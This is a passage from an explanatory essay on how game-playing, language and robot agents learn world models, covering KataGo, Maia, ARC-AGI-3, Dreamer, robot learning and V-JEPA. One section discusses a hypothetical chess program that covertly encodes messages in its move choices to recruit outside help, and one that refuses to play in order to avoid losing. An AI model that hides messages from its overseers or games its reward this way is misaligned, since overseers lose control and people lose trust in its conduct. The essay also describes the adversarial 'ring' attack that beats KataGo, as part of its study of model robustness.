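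These errors don't prevent strong play. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero did as well with its learned model as AlphaZero with the true rules, even when it searched for 100 times as long as in training. Guei and colleagues found that planning corrects many of the model's errors, although very large searches can make play worse. Both programs mainly consider moves that a good player might make, so mistakes about other moves seldom affect the result.

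An opponent can exploit those mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained programs were not good at Go, but they won more than 97% of their games against a version of KataGo that plays far better than any person. In the best-known attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones and captures it. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

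KataGo's search uses the true rules of Go, which are enough to determine that the ring will die. But KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, and the search doesn't look far enough ahead to correct it. Self-play had presumably done little to expose the mistake, since both sides shared it.

The flaw has been hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. A program can therefore master a game and still be seriously wrong about it, even when it has the rules.

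### When the opponent is a person

The independence argument fails when people play against the program or the program learns from their games. People's moves depend on what they have studied, how tired they are and what they find tempting, so the moves contain information about the players.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) shows how much a network can learn about people from their chess moves. It introduced Maia, a set of networks based on AlphaZero's design and trained on games between people on the website Lichess. Maia predicts the move that a person of a given skill level will make, rather than the best move. It is right about half the time, much more often than programs built to win, and related networks predict when someone is about to blunder. Maia has the same kinds of inputs and outputs as AlphaZero, but it learns about people because people made the moves it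 trains on.

Moves can even identify a player. Reid McIlroy-Young, who led the work on Maia, and his colleagues later trained a network to recognize chess players by their style. With 100 games from each candidate for comparison, it picked the right player out of thousands 98% of the time. Singling out one of 2,000 equally likely players takes about 11 bits of information, so a set of someone's games must carry nearly that much about who they are.

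None of this requires a theory of how people think. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia doesn't explicitly model the mental processes behind a move. The paper proposes a method that does, and its full title claims a 25% improvement in prediction.

We can estimate how quickly a chess program could collect information about people. In a position with 32 legal moves, the opponent's choice carries at most five bits. The rules and the demands of good play account for much of that, so suppose that one bit per move reveals something about the player. At 40 moves a game, a million bits would take:

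1,000,000 / 40 = 25,000 games

If each game took ten minutes, that would be about 174 days of continuous play, or just over four hours on a website where the program played 1,000 people at a time. Earlier we allowed a million bits for a fairly detailed model of an office building. But the bits from these games would mostly be about people's chess habits, and none would be about the building unless something in it affected how people played.

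A few patterns in opponents' moves would be evidence about the world outside the game. If queens sometimes stop one square short of an obviously good move, the players may be using an unsteady pointer. If thousands of opponents take up a rare opening on the same day, they probably share a source of news. But as with the thermostat, many different worlds would produce the same moves. A program that played only against copies of Maia would see much the same evidence of human weaknesses, even though none of its opponents were human.

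### Could a chess program use this channel?

Some people have argued in online discussions that a strong enough learner would learn about the world outside the game. If a chess program has any notion of an opponent, even as a black box that produces moves, it can form hypotheses about the opponent and test them by playing. The opponent's moves carry very little information, but an ideal learner that used all of it would eventually have a model of the outside world, because such a model would help it predict moves. It might then use its own moves to influence that world, for instance by spelling out an offer to help anyone who arranged for it to win more often.

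A chess program's moves could carry such a message. If the program has two equally good moves at each turn, its choices can encode 40 bits in a 40-move game, enough for five characters of ordinary computer text. But its opponents would need to understand the language, and the program can't learn English from a list of chess moves. It would have to invent a code and rely on someone to notice the pattern.

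The usual reply is that training gives the program no reason to develop any of this. Better chess wins games against everybody, whereas a crude first guess about the people behind the moves would win hardly any, so training wouldn't reinforce and refine it. Antikythera's *Other Minds* adds that, in game theory, the best move in chess or Go depends only on the board and the rules. A player should assume that the opponent will reply as well as possible, because expecting mistakes can lead the player into a trap. Accordingly, AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, doesn't try to model its opponent's psychology. It also considers the board afresh at every turn and doesn't learn during play, so it couldn't accumulate evidence about an opponent across games.

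The reply is convincing for programs like AlphaGo, but whether it holds depends on the task. Suppose we reward a program for beating people at chess when it starts without its queen. Every move would probably lose against perfect play, so assuming a perfect opponent gives the program no basis for choosing a move. It has to learn which mistakes people make, and a memory of earlier games against the same person would help. The reward would therefore favor learning a model of human chess players, though still not of their jobs or cities.

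The reply also holds only if the program starts with no knowledge except chess. A system that already had broad knowledge of people and could send any text would have other ways to avoid losing. If its reward depended only on never losing a game, it could refuse to play.

### Inputs that nobody intended

All these arguments assume that the designers know what the system's inputs and outputs are. *The Evolved Radio* (2002) describes a case where the designers were wrong. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far, to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some of the circuits that scored well picked up radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and passed that signal on instead of generating one. Selection had produced a sensor that nobody designed,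 because it raised the circuits' scores.

A chess network is much less exposed to its physical surroundings. Bird and Layzell's algorithm selected physical circuits, whereas AlphaZero's training adjusts numbers in a digital computer, which engineers design so that stray signals don't affect the results. The surroundings are more likely to affect a network through timing, but AlphaZero's search always runs 800 simulations per move in training, so a slow processor chooses the same move as a fast one. In its matches against other programs, AlphaZero had a minute per move, so an overheated processor might have completed fewer simulations and chosen a different move. If training had also used a time limit, the temperature of the machine room would have slightly affected the games and therefore the network.

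Some dependence of this sort was probably present in AlphaZero's training anyway. Thousands of processors generated games in parallel, and small delays could have changed the order in which the games reached the network. Using a radio signal improved the evolved circuits' scores, but using such traces of the machine room would not have helped AlphaZero win, so its training had no tendency to make the network detect them.

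## What do results in games show about learning the real world?

AlphaZero became better at chess than any person while working only with board positions and moves. Some people conclude from programs like it that a narrow interface must be enough for learning about the world, while others conclude that reinforcement learning can't learn about the world, since AlphaZero mastered chess without learning anything about rooms or people.

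AlphaZero's skill shows only how well it modelled chess, so the optimists are wrong to treat it as evidence of a model of the world. The pessimists are wrong to blame reinforcement learning for AlphaZero's ignorance of rooms, because its observations in self-play contained nothing about them. No other method would have learned anything about rooms from those observations, not even Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

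Bayes' rule makes the mistake easy to see. If C is a claim and E is some evidence, then:

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

AlphaZero's failure to learn about the real world isn't evidence for or against the claim that reinforcement learning can do so, because self-play would have taught it nothing about the world either way. Its mastery of chess also isn't evidence about what an agent can learn of the world through a narrow interface, because winning at chess doesn't require knowledge of the world. To test whether reinforcement learning can learn about the world, researchers have to keep the learning method and change what the agent observes, as they do when they train robots on real experience.

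### Conditions that games meet

Games do show that a reinforcement learner can model whatever generates its data, at least well enough to win, when that source is fixed, cheap to sample and clearly scored. MuZero did so for both board games and Atari games. An office building meets these conditions much less well:

| Condition | Self-play chess | A robot in an office building |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The rules never change | Physics stays the same, but people move furniture, change locks and leave their jobs |
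| Cheap to sample | AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours | At ten seconds each, 44 million attempts at a door would take one robot 14 years |
| Clearly scored | The rules determine who has won | Nobody has a formula for a tidy room |

AlphaZero also used 5,000 processors, and 5,000 robots could make the same number of attempts in about a day. But someone would have to build the robots, supply the doors and repair both. Chess also has the advantage that every game starts from the same position and the whole board is always visible.

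Some real tasks are more like games. The learning thermostat's room loses heat at a fairly steady rate, and the difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C is an obvious score. The thermostat's readings arrive slowly, but it has only two numbers to learn.

### Practice on many games

An agent that learns to model many games might become good at modelling new ones. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generated the landscapes and goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that received a first-person view and a description of the current goal, and trained on about 700,000 different games. They could then play some games kept out of training, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag.

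DeepMind followed this in 2023 with AdA (Adaptive Agent). Its tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. AdA got several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, so training favoured using the early attempts to discover the rules. On new tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players even though its weights no longer changed, so it had learned a way of experimenting that carried over between tasks. But the same generator produced every task, so this was transfer within one artificial world.

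### ARC-AGI-3

A newer test uses games that have much less in common. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games that an in-house studio designed to differ from existing video games and from one another. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, so a frame carries at most 16,384 bits. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell, so an action carries at most about 12 bits. A game may offer only some of these actions. Nothing happens between actions, so the agent can think for as long as it needs.

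Nobody explains the rules or the goal to the agent. Language models are told only that they are playing a game and should win. The agent has to explore, model how the game responds, work out what counts as winning, and plan. The designers avoided words, numbers and pictures of familiar things. They assumed players would have only basic notions, such as that objects persist, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals.

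Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. This is what it means by the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. The scoring compares the number of actions a, which the agent needed for a level, with the number h that a typical successful person needed:

score for a level ≈ (h / a)²

The score caps the credit for beating the human figure and gives later levels more weight. An agent that completed every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25%, so a low score doesn't always mean that an agent failed to solve the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

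Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes frames to the model and actions back to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness provides the same observations and actions, but improves the model's memory by also preserving its private reasoning between turns and condensing long histories.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
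|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, public games only |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from a revised version of the foundation's paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score at release as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with OpenAI's own harness, and 13.3% on the same games with the official one.

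TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain in a short time. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. This suggests that what the model kept between turns mattered more than how long it reasoned at each turn.

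François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings of this kind if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness built around particular games does not meet these conditions. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another.

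### What success at ARC-AGI-3 implies

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote compact notes on unfamiliar games in its own notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote programs for a maze with moving guards. One modelled the guards' patrols, and another compared predictions with observations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

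These results show that a system can learn a world model of an unfamiliar environment through a fairly narrow interface, with little experience and no instructions. They make it much harder to argue that current AI systems can only reproduce models they acquired in training.

But Astra started with what it had learned from its training data, including how games tend to work. A much smaller learner, a four-layer image network, won a preview contest for the benchmark in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and it succeeded mostly by trying many actions until some combination worked. The preview used different games, so we can't compare this score directly with those in the table, but the result illustrates how a learner without broad knowledge has to explore.

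Developers may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but don't prove it. Astra is newer still, so the same doubt applies to its score.

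Even without that doubt, success in the games would not imply that Astra could learn an office building equally well. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals. In an office, a robot can't undo breaking a shelf, and people keep moving while it thinks. The games also contain no facts about shelves or people, so Astra couldn't learn those facts by playing them.

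### From games to mathematics

Training on games can nevertheless make a language model better at other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained several models by self-play at tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple bargaining game. Each model wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game. The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

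| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Self-play at poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model to 43.4%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7%, so self-play taught the model more than how a good player plays. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits of reasoning carried over from the games. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games they examined and 71% of its mathematics answers. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics answers.

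The games can't have supplied the knowledge that the science questions require, just as self-play taught AlphaZero nothing about the world outside chess. The rules of tic-tac-toe and poker contain no chemistry, so any chemistry in the model came from its earlier training on text or from the researchers' design. Self-play made the model better at using the knowledge it already had. The gains were small for Llama and DeepSeek, which had already been trained further on instructions or reasoning, so some of the Qwen models' improvement may be habits that other kinds of training also produce.

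*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text. After the model was trained on the video game Snake and a puzzle about how far an object had turned, its average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on three mathematics tests and from 44.8% to 57.1% on two geometry tests. When the researchers replaced the correct answers in Snake with random ones, almost all of the improvement disappeared, so the model benefited from learning to play well.

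The model also had help from outside the games, because its prompts included hints written by the language model GPT-4o, such as to find the nearest apple by adding up the horizontal and vertical distances. Removing the hints lowered the geometry score of a model trained only on Snake from 55.0% to 50.1%. The model's total score on seven Atari games it hadn't trained on nearly doubled, but its score fell from 9 to 0 on Breakout and didn't change on Pong.

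*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports that an agent trained on Minesweeper could learn FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, without further changes to its weights. An agent trained on FrozenLake could also learn Minesweeper this way. Since the two games have different rules, the agent carried over a way of reasoning and planning, according to the paper.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

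Minecraft looks more like the real world than chess does, with landscapes, tools, animals, weather and a first-person view. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human data. It learned by acting in the game for up to 100 million steps.

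A robot could rarely afford so many attempts. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained a successor, Dreamer 4, without letting it act in the game at all. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play in three stages:

1. A network learned to predict the next video frames from past frames and actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for tasks such as collecting wood.
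3. The policy practised by reinforcement learning inside the network's predictions, which took the place of the game.

The researchers then ran Dreamer 4 in 1,000 new Minecraft worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier program trained on about a hundred times as much recorded video rarely got further than making sticks.

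Most of what the network learned didn't require a record of the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours of it, the predictions lost little accuracy. In another test, the network received actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape and had to predict the effects of actions in two other regions, which it had seen only in video without actions. By two measures of image quality, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that a full record of the actions would have given. A learner that has watched a lot of video may therefore need relatively few recorded actions to connect its own controls to what it has seen.

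People also tried 16 tasks inside the predicted game, such as building a wall, and completed 14. But the network can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so if a player looks away from something for longer than that, the network can't reliably reproduce it when the player looks back.

Dreamer 4 meets the definition of a world model, but it models Minecraft. If you cut through a tree trunk in the game, the upper part stays in the air. An accurate model of Minecraft has to predict this, but a robot that expected real trees to do the same would be dangerous. The recordings don't show which of the game's regularities also hold in the real world.

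### From simulators to robots

Engineers who write a simulator for robots choose its rules to match the world. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes how OpenAI used such a simulator in 2019 to train a policy that manipulates a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. The policy practised on simulated cubes of many sizes and weights, with many levels of friction. It had a memory, so it could adjust to a particular cube and hand based on how they responded. The policy then worked on a real hand without having practised on one.

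A conventional program chose which faces to turn, and the learned policy only carried out the turns. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts at scrambles that needed 15 turns to solve, and in 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles.

Unlike the language models, this network started with random weights. It could still learn about real objects without touching one, because the simulator's rules included the laws of motion, the shape of the hand and a plausible range for friction, which people had learned by measuring things. The result with the hand therefore doesn't show that a network can learn physics from a closed environment if nobody put the physics there.

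### Is physics just another set of rules?

Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, has argued that the method behind AlphaZero should extend to the real world. In his view, the world follows fairly simple deterministic rules, the laws of physics, and differs from chess only in having far more possible moves. He concludes that a program could simulate the world and train on the results. The journalist Timothy Lee replies in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that this works only for tasks simple enough to simulate well, such as turning a cube.

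Lee's main example is the self-driving car company Waymo. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times as far as a typical American drives in a lifetime. Yet when Lee wrote, its cars still had trouble following directions from police officers. He argues that simulating an officer accurately would require simulating a brain.

A simulation also needs a starting state, which in chess is part of the rules. Lee imagines a Chinese program that plans an invasion of Taiwan. It would need information about troop positions, secret weapons and morale, none of which it could deduce from physics.

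His third objection is that a simulator may leave out dangers its builders don't know about. A rocket might fail because fuel sloshes in its tank, for example. Engineers who don't understand that danger may leave it out of the simulator, and those who do can already design the rocket to avoid it. A rocket that reaches orbit in simulation might therefore still explode on the launch pad. Chess doesn't have this problem, because winning a simulated game is the same as winning a real one.

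The laws of physics may be short, as King says, but a short program can take far too long to run. It also can't predict anything about a particular building without the building's current state, which has to come through sensors or from people. "Deterministic" is too strong as well, because quantum mechanics, as physicists usually apply it, gives probabilities rather than certain outcomes.

Predicting people doesn't always require simulating their brains, so Lee overstates that point. Maia predicts the moves of human chess players fairly well after training on their games, and a simulator could imitate police officers in a similar way. Dreamer 4's method suggests that simulators could also learn from recordings. Hafner and colleagues trained the same kind of network on video of robots, and people could then steer an imagined robot to pick up objects or flip over a bowl. Both examples still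 support Lee's central claim that a realistic simulator depends on data from the world, because Maia needed records of human games and the robot simulator needed video of real robots.

### "Elephants Don't Play Chess"

Rodney Brooks made a broader case against starting from games. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), he observed that elephants have intelligence worth studying even though they can't play chess. He argued that researchers who worked with symbols had left out the hard part, connecting the symbols to the world. His alternative, the physical grounding hypothesis, was that an intelligent system needs sensors and actuators to connect its representations to its physical surroundings. His group built robots on this principle, including a six-legged robot that walked over rough ground and another that collected drink cans.

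Brooks was right that mastering chess would not lead to competence in ordinary surroundings. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any program he could have had in mind, but it cannot collect cans. He also expected reasoning and language to be fairly simple to add once machines could move about and react, because evolution took much longer to produce insects than to get from apes to people. Instead, language models without bodies solved hard mathematics problems and unfamiliar puzzle games while robots were still learning to handle everyday objects.

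Those models learned from text written by people with bodies, so a defender of Brooks could argue that their knowledge was indirectly grounded. But that would weaken his hypothesis, because it would imply that a system can benefit from someone else's sensors. The Rubik's Cube policy also fits his hypothesis poorly, since it learned in a simulator and needed a real hand only to use its skill. On the other hand, engineers designed most of his robots' behaviour, so we can't learn much from the robots' successes or limits about what a reinforcement learner with a body could find out.

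## What have agents learned through cameras and motors?

A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator, recordings to imitate or a preprogrammed gait. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained it and three other robots, all with the same settings, using an earlier version of the Dreamer programs that later found diamonds in Minecraft.

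| Robot | Inputs | Actions | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, four legs | Motor angles, orientation, angular velocity | Angles for 12 motors, 20 times a second | 1 hour | Rolls over, stands and walks |
| UR5, an industrial arm | Camera, joint angles, gripper position | Small steps along three axes, gripper open or shut, twice a second | 8 hours | Moves 2.5 balls a minute between two bins |
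| XArm, a cheaper arm | The same, plus a depth camera | The same, once every two seconds | 10 hours | Moves a soft object 3.1 times a minute |
| Sphero Ollie, on wheels | Overhead camera | Torques for two motors, twice a second | 2 hours | Drives to a fixed spot and stays near it |

At these rates each robot took between about 14,000 and 72,000 actions, whereas DreamerV3 had up to 100 million steps in Minecraft. The legged robot rolled off its back within five minutes and learned to stand about 20 minutes later. Once it could walk, the researchers kept knocking it over with a pole. Within ten more minutes, it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

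In the same hour, a standard algorithm without a world model learned only to roll over. That comparison comes from a single training run, though. On the wheeled robot, another algorithm without a world model did about as well as Dreamer.

The designers also helped the legged robot by using its reward to divide the task into stages. The reward's five parts were for an upright body, the positions of the hips, shoulders and knees, and forward speed. Each part counted only while all the earlier ones were at least 0.7. This robot had no camera, so its model could represent how its body responds to its motors but not whether there was a wall ahead.

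### From camera frames to actions

Dreamer's model is a latent world model, which means that it predicts a compact summary of the next observation instead of every pixel. It has four networks:

- The encoder combines the new sensor readings x_t with the previous state s_{t−1} and action a_{t−1} to produce the current state s_t.
- The dynamics network predicts s_t from s_{t−1} and a_{t−1} alone, without the new readings.
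- The decoder reconstructs the readings from s_t.
- The reward network predicts the reward.

Suppose the office robot closes its gripper on a mug. The dynamics network predicts the next state, and the encoder then computes that state from the new camera frame. Training reduces the difference between the two, along with the errors in the reconstructed frame and predicted reward. MuZero's hidden state could omit anything that didn't affect rewards, values or moves. Dreamer's reconstruction error penalizes such omissions, so its state has to include at least some of what the camera shows, even when it doesn't affect the reward.

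The policy then practises inside the model. From a state the robot has actually been in, it imagines 16 steps, which is 0.8 seconds for the legged robot and 32 seconds for the XArm. Another network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow. The two sources combine into a target for each step:

V_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ) · v(s_{t+1}) + λ · V_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the target relies on the critic after a single step, and with λ near 1, it relies on the predicted rewards to the end of the imagined stretch. Training adjusts the critic to match these targets and the policy to increase them, but doesn't change the world model, which might otherwise drift towards overly optimistic predictions. When the robot moves, the policy turns the current state directly into an action, without searching through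 possible futures.

The arms learned some behaviors nobody had planned. Wu and colleagues had tied the XArm's object to its gripper with a string to keep the object from getting stuck in corners, and the arm learned to pull the object out by the string before grasping it. The robot learned this from real string and soft material, which a simulator would have had to model accurately.

### Practice after demonstrations

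The strongest real-world results of the last two years come from agents that start with far more prior knowledge. These agents use vision-language-action models, networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale. Its example is RECAP, a method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues used in *π∗0.6* (2025) to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

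Each robot had two six-jointed arms and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. Its network chose joint positions 50 times a second. Before any practice, the network had learned from web images and text, and from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

RECAP then uses the robot's own attempts. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward is −1 for every step until the task is done, with a large penalty for failing. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than this network predicted:

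A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the network estimates that a shirt needs 1,000 more steps. If 50 steps later it estimates 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot has crumpled the shirt and the estimate is now 1,200, the advantage is −250. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works, the label is set to positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

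Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections. Their success rate rose above 90%, and they folded about 50% more items per hour. In a stricter test, where a shirt's collar had to face up, the success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours, and a factory used the box robot's products. People still had to judge attempts and reset the scene, and for some tasks they also had to take over when things went wrong.

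The rewards carried little information. An attempt at folding a T-shirt could last up to 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps, so its outcome and duration supplied at most about 13 bits, and all 600 attempts at most about 8,000. The robot must have learned most of what it knew about cloth from the demonstrations and from the images and movements recorded during practice.

This success also doesn't show that the robot has a world model. The value function predicts one number, not what the cameras would show if the robot pulled the left sleeve instead of the right. The policy may contain more than that, but the tests measured only success and speed. A successor, π0.7, also receives pictures of intermediate goals and information about each recording, which let it benefit from lower-quality data, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*.

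Smaller systems can now learn a single skill in an hour or two. *Mulligan* (2026) reports that QT-Opt, a 2018 program that learned to grasp from camera images, needed months of robot time across a fleet. Some later programs need only minutes on one robot, but they practise from a narrow range of starting positions. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) tested a much wider range. After 160 minutes of training, its method succeeded in 75% of attempts at three real-world tasks, compared with 40% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which a person can intervene.

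Such interventions can account for much of the experience. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), an arm averaged a success rate of 82.5% on five tasks after about 63 minutes of training, but a person controlled it for 32% of the steps. Part of the difference between two methods may also be luck. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) used one training run and one operator for each combination of task and method, because repeating runs on real robots costs too much, and notes that earlier studies did the same.

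### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

Video is much cheaper than robot time. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, therefore trained a model mostly by watching. In the first stage, an encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hid patches of each video and trained the network to predict the encoder's representation of the missing parts, by reducing:

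‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here y is the full video, x is the video with patches removed, and Δ marks where the gaps are. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a slowly changing average of recent versions of E. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Because the target is a representation, the model can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass. The error would be zero if the encoder gave all videos the same representation. Training discourages this by treating Ē's output as fixed.

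The second stage added actions. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. For each frame, the network received the encoded image, the gripper's position, angle and opening, and how these changed by the next frame. It learned to predict the next encoded image. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards or descriptions of the tasks. Each action was a movement of the gripper. A conventional controller handled the motor voltages, so the model didn't have to learn how the motors behave.

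The robot plans as follows:

1. It encodes the current camera frame and a photograph of the goal.
2. It draws 800 random candidate actions and predicts the encoded frame that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the candidates whose predictions are closest to the encoded goal and draws new ones around them. It does this ten times.
4. It carries out the average of the final candidates, takes a new frame and starts again.

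Choosing each action took 16 seconds. Cosmos, a model that predicted full video, took four minutes per action even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates, and it never completed a pick-and-place task.

The researchers tried the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The table compares the system with Octo, a network that imitates recorded robot movements. Each rate is based on ten attempts in each laboratory.

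| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

For the last two tasks, people gave the robot three photographs showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. Without the first two photographs, the robot gets stuck. To move a cup, the gripper may first have to travel away from the cup's destination, and the planner rejects that movement because it makes the next frame less like the goal. Planning further ahead would help, but prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

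*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) solves part of this problem by adding a second model that predicts in larger steps and was trained on stretches of up to four seconds. The system first plans a few large steps to the goal, then uses the first predicted state as a target for the detailed model. Both models learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings. Given only the final photograph, the system placed a cup in 70% of attempts and a box in 60%, while the detailed model alone failed every time. The system did about as well with the cup as a vision-language-action model trained on roughly 77 times as much data, and better with the box, although the vision-language-action model received its goals in words.

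Researchers are also changing how such models learn. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains a hierarchy of world models end to end. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) focuses on "dense" features, which describe each part of an image as well as the whole scene. A robot needs this detail to place its fingers on the rim of a cup.

### One child's view

A million hours is over a century of continuous video, far more than any child sees. *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested what a network could learn from 61 hours of recordings by a camera on one child's head. The recordings were made when the child was between 6 and 25 months old and covered about 1% of his waking life. The network received about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, and learned to give matching representations to frames and utterances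 that occurred together.

The model was then tested on matching a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures from the child's recordings. It picked the right picture 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. So one child's ordinary experience contains enough information to connect some words with things, without any built-in knowledge of language. The connections transferred poorly to pictures of unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, where the model was right only about 35% of the time.

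The network didn't learn a world model in the sense used here. The child's movements aimed the camera, but the network had no record of his motor commands and no way to act. It also received the speech as text, so somebody had already separated the words from the noise. The tests covered words for visible things and didn't measure whether the network could predict that a ball would roll.

### Does rich input lead to correct physics?

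Psychologists test infants' expectations by showing them possible events and impossible ones, such as a ball that disappears behind a screen and never comes out. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible events. Researchers can run a similar test on a video model by checking whether its prediction error is larger for the impossible events.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) compared the first V-JEPA's prediction errors on physically possible and impossible videos. On a test called IntPhys, its error was larger for the impossible video 98% of the time, and even versions trained on a week of video did better than chance. But IntPhys uses simple animated scenes. Florian Bordes and colleagues (2025) made a harder version, IntPhys 2, on which most of the models they tried performed close to chance, while people were almost always right.

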